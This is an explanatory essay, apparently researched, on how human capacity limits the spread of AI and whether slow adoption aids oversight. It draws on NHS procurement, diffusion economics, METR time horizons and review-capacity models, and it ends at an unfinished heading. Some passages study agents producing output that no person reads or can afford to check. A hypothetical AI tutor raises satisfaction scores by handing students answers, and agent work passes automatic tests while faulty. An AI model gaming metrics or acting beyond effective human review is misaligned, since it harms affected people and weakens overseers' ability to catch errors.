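# What happens to the human adoption bottleneck when AI agents become the main consumers of AI output

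## What is the human adoption bottleneck?

The human adoption bottleneck is the limit that people's time, attention, skill and authority to approve place on how fast a technology comes into use. Before people use a new technology, they have to hear of it, judge whether it works, fit it into what they already do and get permission. Economic historians have described such limits for electricity and the tractor. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems have begun to call on other AI systems, and a program can request a translation or a credit check without a sales demonstration. If machines consume most AI output, the human limit may ease or shift elsewhere.

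In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "adoption" for the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, and "diffusion" for the wider social process through which adoption rises. They add that adoption means using a technology, not just having access to it. Even if a company releases a product to everyone on one day, people will still need time to change their habits around it.

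### One purchase in five steps

In July 2023 NHS England, which leads England's public health service, launched a £21 million programme to put AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans into hospitals. Sixty-six NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, took part through 12 regional imaging networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents. The trusts went through the same five steps as a company does: noticing, evaluating, integrating, approving and using.

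Noticing products took little effort here because the suppliers came to the buyers. Each network received four to nine tenders, all from suppliers that had already shown they met national rules on medical devices, data protection and cyber security, so no hospital spent time on unqualified products. For commercial buyers, chatbots have cut the search for software from months to minutes, according to G2's *2026 Buyer Behavior Report* (2026), which draws on the software review company's survey of more than 1,000 buyers.

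Evaluating the tenders took far longer. Panels of radiologists, radiographers and technical staff scored each tender separately and then agreed on a winner. Only two of the sixteen suppliers that tendered won a contract. Some panel members doubted they could tell the tools apart, and some had so many technical documents to read that they risked missing important details. Losing suppliers then sent queries and legal challenges. The programme expected contracts by November 2023. The three networks the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, so a step planned for four months took eight to fourteen.

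This step can catch faults that a supplier's own tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that somebody has already spotted the problem. A buyer might find such a fault by testing the product on local patients, but has almost no chance of finding it in the supplier's accuracy figures. Business buyers seem to have learned this. Those in a survey published by Fortune (2026) wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before they committed.

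To integrate the tool, staff had to connect it to each trust's radiology records and image archive. Trusts used different systems, so staff often had to repeat the work for each one. They tried the tool on old scans and then ran it in "shadow mode", in which the software processes current scans but nobody acts on the results, so errors don't harm patients.

Approval overlapped with integration. Each trust had its own forms and committees for data protection and patient safety. Many would not or could not process another trust's paperwork, and some committees met rarely. Part of this delay achieved nothing, but part of it was useful. Reviewers at one site noticed that access to the diagnostic system was not set person by person, so staff could open the AI tool before being trained. The site started a training log, though its staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely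 in an emergency department, where more people come and go. In the three closely studied networks, it took between about two and nine months to get from signature to clinical use.

The last step, using the output, continues for as long as the tool is in service. Radiologists and other readers had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, and theirs took precedence. That rule requires reading time for every scan, and it gives the reader an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. The programme ran so late that Ramsay and colleagues could not study daily use, so they have no count of the mistakes that readers caught. The first sites went live in May 2024, five months behind plan. By June 2025 the tools were in use at 43 of the 66 trusts.

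Companies report a milder version of the same thing. *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?* (Rose, 2026) presents a survey by Levelpath, which sells purchasing software and so has an interest in finding that purchasing is slow. Among AI purchases above $10,000, 72% took 11 weeks or more, compared with 57% of traditional software purchases, and 58% of AI buyers involved seven or more people. The most common cycle for AI was 16 to 20 weeks, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain Leaders Struggle to Keep up With AI Spend Control*, which reports on the same survey. These times run from the first need to final approval, so they leave out any work after the contract.

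Buyers cite security review as a cause of delay more often than any other. In EMA's *The State of AI Friction*, an April 2026 survey of 152 technology and security leaders, 82.9% said that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects before production, mostly by a month or longer. Sometimes the reviewers find real problems with the product. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes projects that stall after a successful pilot because lawyers or security staff raise issues the product's designers hadn't planned for. The technology itself seems to be a lesser cause. Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), a venture investor's survey of 150 large buyers, found that 83% turn fewer than half of their AI pilots into working systems. Integration complexity was the leading reason, and "didn't work as promised" came sixth.

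Buying software can also take so long that the original need is no longer relevant. IT Brew's *Why does buying software take so long?* cites a survey in which 45% of software decision-makers said this had happened.

### Why some organisations are faster

Absorptive capacity, a concept from management research, helps to explain why the same tool reached some trusts many months before others. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their evidence from psychology includes students who learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had first learned Pascal, another programming language.

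A firm's absorptive capacity depends on more than its employees' individual abilities, because knowledge has to get from the person who encounters it to the person who can use it. Firms often rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that the colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation, and that when technology changes fast in uncertain directions, one gatekeeper may not know where in the firm new information is needed. They recommended exposing a broad range of staff to outside developments in such periods. They also argued that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may be unable to catch up later.

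The NHS programme fits the description well. Network leads who had bought AI before shared their specifications and questions with those who had not. Most networks trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. A supplier could not have shipped this knowledge with the software.

### When the user is a program

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little guidance along the way. It usually reaches other software through an API, an interface that lets one program request a service from another. Its language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually bill by the token.

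In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot queries a specialist medical agent. The person is using the chatbot, which is itself a user of the specialist agent.

The chatbot's query exists because a person wanted an answer, so it does not imply that the machine has wants of its own. Economists call this derived demand, meaning demand for an input that exists because someone wants the final product. Bakers, for example, buy flour because people want bread. Agents change how many transactions lie behind each human want and how many of those transactions a person sees.

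Agents may also fail to get people what they want. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that nobody can write down their preferences for every possible choice, so an agent that shops for a person will sometimes choose something that person would not have chosen.

Agents do not necessarily escape the bottleneck either. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, an economist's reply to Hadfield and Koh, Bryan (2025) observes that a worker can try a chatbot alone, while the most valuable uses of agents require an organisation to change its reporting lines, contracts and rules. He ranks five challenges from easiest to hardest: explaining the task to the agent, making sure it tries to do the task, making sure it can succeed among other agents and people, getting it the information it needs, and getting partners, customers and regulators to permit it. Better models help mainly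 with the earlier challenges, and the later ones look much like integrating and approving.

### Four degrees of delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, along with splitting up a task. For the adoption bottleneck, it is useful to distinguish four degrees of delegation by how much of the AI output a person still reads.

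1. *A person reads every output.* This is the ordinary chatbot conversation, and also the NHS arrangement. Consumption cannot grow faster than people can read.

2. *A person's agent makes many calls and the person reads the result.* A programmer asks for a repair, the agent searches files, runs tests and rewrites code, and the programmer looks at the finished change. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, mostly as OpenAI's own staff or contractors. More than 10% of its users managed three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Review coverage, the share of outputs that a person examines before they take effect, falls here even when the person reads the final result with care.

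3. *An agent buys or calls another party's AI service within a budget.* The person approves a spending limit and some rules in advance, and the software does the noticing and much of the evaluating. Few buyers are ready for this. Only 9% of those whom G2 surveyed would let an agent make purchases within approved guardrails. Rose reports more willingness when the question names a sum: 20% would allow purchases under $10,000 with the right controls, and a further 14% would allow them under $1,000. Approval gets awkward in a new way, too. Bryan asks who will sign a contract of 20,000 pages, negotiated by agents, that no human could understand, and whether that person should be liable for it.

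4. *Output passes between agents and no person reads it.* One firm's stock-control agent might ask a supplier's agent for a forecast and adjust an order on the strength of it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so that a small misunderstanding at the start travels all the way down. How much this matters depends on the task. An agent can discard a bad draft, but it cannot recall a financial trade or an email, and some results (a mathematical proof, for instance) are cheap for a machine to check while open-ended research is not.

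One job can contain several of these degrees. In the medical example, the person reads the chatbot's reply but never sees what the specialist agent sent to the chatbot. Feng and colleagues use a different scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Because their user can be an AI, a system may have an approver at every stage and still have no human in it. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before each action.

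### Who is the main consumer?

Whether agents are becoming the main consumers of AI output depends on what one counts. Requests are the easiest to count, but counting them gives machines a larger share, since an agent may open dozens of pages where a person opens two. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), an investor research report, attributes 57.5% of web page requests to bots, a category that also includes search crawlers and other simple programs.

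Tokens measure the volume of text that models process. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, agents used nearly five times as many tokens as people did in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are stored text that the model reuses as the agent works. Cached tokens are much cheaper than fresh ones, so agents' lead in spending is smaller than their lead in tokens.

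Spending is therefore a better guide to economic importance, but the estimates are rough. PitchBook values the work that AI could affect at about $20 trillion and estimates that about 1% of it goes through agents. That 1% is a share of work, not of AI spending, so it isn't closely comparable to the token figures.

The number of decisions that take effect without a person making or checking them is the closest measure of oversight, but nobody has a good count. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm may use AI tools without handing over any economically meaningful choice, and that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human overrides do not yet exist.

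Counting users and counting tokens can give different pictures of adoption, even within one company's records. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Among people with individual accounts, fewer than 1% used Codex in a four-week period, yet it produced 16.5% of their output tokens. Among users in organisations, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of their output tokens. A large token share does not mean that machines read the output, since a person may have read every finished result.

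### Two claims to test

People who worry about the loss of the bottleneck usually hold two beliefs together, and the evidence for each is different.

One claim is that human limits slowed the deployment of AI. The NHS case partly supports this, but old computer systems and legal challenges from suppliers that lost bids also delayed the programme, and more readers or faster committees would not have removed those obstacles. In other cases, weak products or high prices may explain the slow deployment instead.

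The other belief is that the delay helped people oversee the technology. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check the technology and has the power to act on what they find. The reviewers who noticed the gap in staff training met both conditions. Staff who filled in the same safety assessment on a different trust's form probably learned little about the tool. If most of the delay was repeated paperwork like this, agents that skip it remove less protection than you would expect from its length. If much of it was real checking, somebody has to find another way to do it.

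## Has limited human capacity slowed the spread of AI?

Nearly two years after the NHS programme began, a third of its trusts still weren't using a chest-scan tool, but one programme can't show that people's limits slow the spread of AI in general. A wider test has to separate how good the technology is from how much of it people use, and economists have had a model for that since the 1960s.

### The Nelson–Phelps model

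Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, noted that better-educated American farmers tended to take up profitable new methods earlier. They thought this was because these farmers got more out of farm journals and seed companies' literature, and could tell a promising idea from a poor one. A farmer who couldn't do that was sensible to wait until his friends had profited from the method. They admitted that some of the pattern might have another cause, since prosperous, forward-looking families could also afford more schooling.

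Their model tracks two quantities. T is the frontier, the level of technology that people would be using if every improvement spread at once. A is the level they actually use. In each period, users close some fraction of the distance between the two:

A′ = Φ(h) × (T − A)

Here A′ is the speed at which A rises, and h is human capital, meaning the education of the people who decide on new methods. Φ (phi) is the rate at which they close the gap, and it rises with h. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology in use:

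A′/A = Φ(h) × (T − A)/A

Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate g. When A is far behind, the right-hand side is large, so A grows faster than T and the gap narrows. When A is close behind, it grows more slowly than T and the gap widens. The two balance when A also grows at rate g. Setting A′/A equal to g and rearranging gives

A/T = Φ/(Φ + g)

With g = 0.3, the frontier grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year. If Φ is 0.1, users settle at 0.1/0.4, or 25% of the frontier. If Φ is 1, they settle at 1/1.3, or 77%. The gap can also be measured in years, as the time since the frontier was at today's level of use.

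| Φ (rate of closing the gap) | g (growth of the frontier) | Technology in use, as a share of the frontier | Years behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 77% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 63% | 0.8 |

In the long run, A grows at rate g whatever the value of Φ, so limited human capacity lowers the level of technology in use but not its growth rate. Rapid growth in AI use therefore doesn't prove that the bottleneck has gone. If the frontier's growth rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and human capacity stays the same, use also grows faster, even as it falls from 25% to 14% of what is possible.

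Raising Φ, by contrast, removes a bottleneck and produces a burst of catching up, which is larger the further behind people were. If Φ rose from 0.1 to 1 overnight, use would cover half the distance from 25% to 77% in about six months, and growth would then slow towards g. Nelson and Phelps drew a related lesson about education, which has a higher return when technology is advancing quickly, because in a stagnant economy everyone eventually reaches the frontier, educated or not.

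They called their models "excessively simple", and one simplification matters a great deal for AI. In the equation, Φ depends only on human capital, but in real data a high price, a ban or a shortage of chips would also make A rise slowly. We can therefore use the model to work out what follows if human capacity is the limit, but not to test whether it is.

### How long earlier technologies took

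In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over roughly two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. By this measure AI chatbots have hardly any lag, since anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022.

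A country can start using a technology long before it benefits much from it. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes this delay with electric motors. Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to pass half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work, in lighter, single-story buildings.

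Human capacity was part of that delay, since engineers and managers had to learn to design a different sort of factory. But owners had also already paid for working steam plant, and it made sense to run it until it wore out. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot has no such plant to scrap, but it may still have to reorganise its work, which is the slow part in David's account.

### How many firms use AI

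Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, as Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). In September 2023, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the rate to about 18%, so the figures from before and after the change aren't comparable.

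Under the wider wording, AI use rose from 17.3% of firms in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison's averages of the last six surveys are 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. Later figures may be hard to compare with these, because since 19 October the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. An executive order required the change.

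Other sources give much higher numbers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from the corporate card company Ramp and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey in May and June said that their organisations used AI regularly. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains why these figures don't conflict. In the McKinsey survey, 36% of respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and Ramp's data cover only its own sample of businesses. The Census gives a five-person roofing company the same weight as a bank. When its researchers weighted firms by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%, as The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports.

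These rates don't measure how much work AI does. The best evidence on that is *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Over the previous three years, 89% reported no effect on their firm's productivity and more than 90% reported none on employment. Executives are not typical users, and programmers would surely report more hours. Even so, most of these firms had adopted AI without yet changing much.

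### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their capabilities by "time horizon". Its researchers pay skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and record how long they take. A model attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, and that it is a misreading to treat it as how long an agent can work unattended.

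In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year.

Growth in METR's time horizon can't be compared directly with growth in the Census figures. Between November 2025 and October 2026 the share of US firms using AI grew by a factor of 1.4, while at METR's rate the time horizon would have grown nearly eightfold. But a share that starts at 17% can't grow eightfold. The horizon also can't be used as T in the Nelson–Phelps equation, because a model with twice the horizon doesn't make a firm twice as productive. Equal multiples of the horizon aren't even equal steps in difficulty.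 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems solid, but the horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

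A bigger doubt is whether the progress carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark most of them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their scores drop substantially when somebody judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

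AI capabilities are advancing very fast on work that a machine can grade. On other work, nobody knows exactly how capable AI is, so it is hard to say how far users lag behind what it can do.

### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the best-known case that people and organisations determine how fast AI spreads. They separate three stages, which a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates with a research tool for law firms: a company builds a better language model (invention), somebody turns it into a useful product for lawyers (innovation), and law firms adopt the product on a large scale (diffusion). Invention can progress very quickly without much diffusion.

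Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" by comparison with electricity and the internet, so the term allows for enormous effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also corrects readers who adopted their view because one new model, GPT-5, was a disappointment. Their argument concerns what happens after a model is released, so neither a steep METR curve nor a flat one would settle whether it is right.

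The obvious objection is that AI has spread unusually fast. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. More than half of Ramp's business customers were paying for AI less than four years after ChatGPT came out, while electric motors took about four decades to reach a similar point in factories.

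In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the comparison with computers. They pointed out that a computer was expensive while a chatbot is free to try, and that most of those adults used AI so little that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. More than a year later, Yotzov and colleagues found 1.5 hours of use a week, which suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about how little people use AI, though their critics are right about how many people use it.

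The thesis could become impossible to refute if its defenders can dismiss every fast-growing number as mere access. To test it, someone has to say in advance which number would count. Hours of use would be a reasonable measure for people, but not for agents, which can work for hours on a request that took a minute to type.

The latest defence, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), allows for more dramatic change than the first essay might suggest. It announces a research organisation to study bottlenecks in the effects of AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect adaptation to need "dramatic institutional change", but they still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities does. They contrast this with a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks.

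Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. One early sign of this is a heavily redacted METR study from November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. In the Nelson–Phelps model, though, faster progress raises g, which would leave people further behind the frontier even as they used better technology each year. The bottleneck eases only if AI also raises Φ, for example by doing the evaluating and integrating that people do now.

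### Do people get better at using AI?

If skill limits the use of AI, practice should help. Anthropic (2026) studied how people used Claude during one week in February 2026, drawing on a sample of a million conversations from its chat product and its API. The study compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

The long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, perhaps because they brought easier tasks. The difference shrank to about 3 points among users making the same narrow kind of request, such as corporate financial analysis, and was about 4 points after also accounting for the model, the type of use and the country.

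Those controls account for differences between tasks better than differences between people. Someone who signed up early may be a programmer who would have done well on the first day. People who got poor results and gave up are missing from the data, so the older group contains mostly satisfied customers. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The outcome measure is also a problem, because Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded and may have rated a fluent one as successful even if the person couldn't use the answer.

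The researchers could settle much of this by following the same people from their first week, including those who leave. Until they do, a gap of 3 to 5 points is modest evidence for learning. Even if the whole gap came from learning, it would be too small to explain why so many firms that have AI do so little with it. But a study of individual chats can't measure what an organisation has to learn, and that kind of learning took most of the time in the NHS programme.

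The experienced users were also more likely to work back and forth with Claude, and less likely to give it an instruction and let it finish the task alone. Anthropic had expected the opposite. At least in chat, skilled use seems to take more of a person's attention, so practice alone may not ease the bottleneck.

### Other reasons for slow use

A firm might use AI sparingly because the models often fail. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average doesn't help a buyer much if they can't tell in advance which group a job belongs to.

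Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the problem is worse in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research, he calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The companies and METR may not count a task or a success in the same way, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But if Naam is even roughly right, much of the apparent gap between A and T comes from an error in estimating T. Poor reliability may also help explain the data company Databricks' finding that few firms run agents at scale. However, the large buyers in Madrona's survey ranked "didn't work as promised" only sixth among their reasons for abandoning pilots.

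Price seems to affect which model people choose. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage for a task, the share of work going to the most expensive class of model rises by 2.8 percentage points among Claude's API users, who pay by the token, and by 1.5 points among users of the chat product. Price seems less likely to stop firms from starting to use AI, because subscriptions are cheap. In the Census figures, firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with five to nineteen, though they presumably have less money. This is weak evidence, because the smaller firms also have fewer people to consult, the difference is only a point or two, and Willison's chart doesn't show the survey's margin of error.

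A shortage of computing capacity would show up as usage caps and queues. Claude's subscribers do face caps, and Anthropic suggests that some of them save the strongest model for hard tasks to avoid reaching the limit. Such caps could restrain heavy users, but they can't explain why an executive uses AI for only 1.5 hours a week.

Some heavily regulated industries have above-average AI adoption, which suggests that regulation is not the main obstacle. In Ramp's data, finance and insurance rank second, behind the information sector. Kent Applied's chart puts health care and social assistance at 27.6%, above the rate for all US businesses. These figures may mostly reflect low-risk uses, such as drafting letters, so regulation may still limit the use of AI in diagnosis or lending. The security and compliance reviews that delayed projects in EMA's survey reflect both regulation and firms' own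 caution, which are hard to separate.

*Weak demand.* People may not want much more AI than they have. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, argues that AI has given most people hardly any tangible new goods, and calls it a rounding error in everyday life. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three years. 69% of their firms already used AI, and 75% expected to be using it by the end of that period. But low expectations can also come from inexperience, because a manager who has never seen AI used well has little reason to ask for it.

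Surveys taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, because a firm that lacks skilled staff often also has old computers, a tight budget and cautious lawyers. Cases where one of these factors changes and the rest stay the same would be more informative.

| What changes | What a quick rise in use would suggest |
|---|---|
| A more reliable model arrives at the same price, in a product the firm has already approved | Unreliable models were holding use back |
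| The price falls and the model stays the same | Cost was the limit |
| The supplier lifts its usage caps | Compute was the limit |
| One country permits a use that a similar country still forbids | Regulation was the limit |
| A firm gives training, or a faster route to approval, to a random half of its teams | Human capacity was the limit |

If use barely rose after any of these changes, weak demand would be the most likely explanation. The limits can also interact, since a better model and staff training may each have little effect without the other. A careful trial would introduce them separately and then together.

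The NHS programme is a rough version of the last test in the table. Its trusts had the same source of funding and the same national rules, so neither can explain why some had a working tool more than a year before others. Experienced buyers helped other networks, which suggests that human capacity made a difference. But nobody assigned that experience at random, and the trusts also had different computer systems. On this evidence, limited human capacity is a good explanation for slow, shallow use inside organisations that already want AI. It only weakly explains why three quarters of American firms reported no use.

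## Has slow adoption helped people oversee AI?

A long delay in adopting AI is weak evidence that a firm is checking it carefully, because the firm may have other reasons to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, a firm can sensibly hold back because a better system may soon replace the current one. That firm could wait a year and learn nothing about safety, so what people do during the delay is better evidence of checking than how long it lasts.

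### Three ways that human use works as a check

The most familiar check is a user who notices errors. Users need enough attention and knowledge to disagree with the AI, and they lose some independence once they have seen its answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this anchoring bias, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. The NHS rule that radiologists finish their own reading before seeing the AI's directly guards against this bias.

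People who approve a product or an action can also refuse it, but this is a useful check only if they understand what they are approving and their refusal stops it. The check worked when NHS reviewers noticed the gap in staff training.

Slow adoption also protects everyone who has not adopted yet. If five hospitals find a fault in a product, 500 others can avoid it, and the five can return to their old method while they still have staff who know it. This only works if somebody recognises the fault and tells the others. With Epic's sepsis tool, recognising it meant comparing the tool's warnings with what happened to patients, because a hospital would have learned very little from counting the warnings alone.

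### How much can people review?

Ten reviewers who each do eight reviews a day can do 80 in total. If their organisation produces 60 outputs a day, they can review all of them. If it produces 800, they can review at most 10%, and less if two people review the same output. To cover all 800, each reviewer would have to do 80 a day, which in an eight-hour day cuts the time per review from an hour to six minutes.

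The share of outputs reviewed overstates how well review protects people, because reviewers miss some faults even in what they check. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty and reviewers catch four out of five faults in the outputs they check. At 60 outputs a day, they check all three faulty outputs and miss 0.6 faults on average. At 800 outputs a day, they check only about four of the 40 faulty outputs and catch about three, so about 37 take effect. A 13-fold increase in output therefore leads to about 60 times as many missed faults.

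Reviewers can still learn a lot from a sample. If 5% of the 800 outputs are faulty, a random sample of 80 has an over 98% chance of including at least one faulty output. If only one of the 800 is faulty, the chance is 10%. Sampling can reveal common faults but is unlikely to catch rare ones, so it suits draft emails better than payments. A firm can also send the riskiest outputs to its reviewers first, if it can identify them in advance.

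Slow adoption helps people oversee AI by keeping its output close to what they can review. Agents can push output far beyond that, because one request can produce hundreds of outputs while reviewers have the same number of hours.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of the whole economy around this problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) They line up all tasks from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. For the task at position i,

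cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, w is the wage, t is the time before a mistake in that task shows, and S is the stock of human experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because someone stays responsible for the result throughout. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a job will turn out.

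Agents take over a task when automating it costs less than the wage. People can afford to check it when verifying it costs less than B, the most that a firm will pay for checking. These two tests sort tasks into four zones. The last two columns of the table illustrate this with made-up numbers, in which w is 1, K doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and people can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard.

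| Zone | Cheap enough to automate? | Cheap enough to check? | Share of tasks, K = 0.4 | Share of tasks, K = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 20% | 40% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30% | 10% |

An AI tutor could fall in the runaway risk zone. It might raise students' satisfaction scores by giving them the answers, and the school would not find out until much later how little they had learned.

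The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example, it rises from −10 percentage points (40 − 50) to 30 (80 − 50). Even when the gap is negative, a fifth of all tasks are already done by agents and are too expensive for people to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the runaway risk zone as the real source of danger.

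The verifiable share is the share of tasks that are cheap both to automate and to check, which is the safe industrial zone. It doubles in the example, although the paper warns repeatedly that it will shrink. For it to shrink, human experience has to fall. (The paper sometimes uses the same symbol for the checked share of the work that agents already do, which stays at half here.)

In the model, experience falls as agents take over routine work, because juniors become experts by doing that work. Experience settles at the sum of routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If agents take over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training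 data that make their own work cheaper to automate.

### Why a firm might skip the checks

In the model, firms often use AI output they can't check, because they keep the savings and other people bear much of the damage. Expensive checking therefore slows deployment less than it would if firms refused to use such output.

Suppose an agent saves a firm $100,000 a year. Checking its work would cost $60,000 and would prevent an expected $90,000 of damage, two thirds of which would fall on customers and other outsiders. The firm gains $70,000 without checks and $40,000 with them, so it skips them. But for the firm and outsiders combined, the agent is worth $10,000 unchecked and $40,000 checked. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would choose to check.

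Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Its size is the amount of work agents do, times the share nobody verifies, times the share that departs from what people wanted. If agents produce 800 outputs a day, 90% of them unreviewed and 5% faulty, then 36 faulty outputs a day go unreviewed. Such work can pass every automatic test and look productive until the damage appears. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from MIT's business school, Catalini compares this to technical debt, the repairs that programmers put off. Murray also notes that code often ships before anyone has fully reviewed it.

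### Which results come from the assumptions

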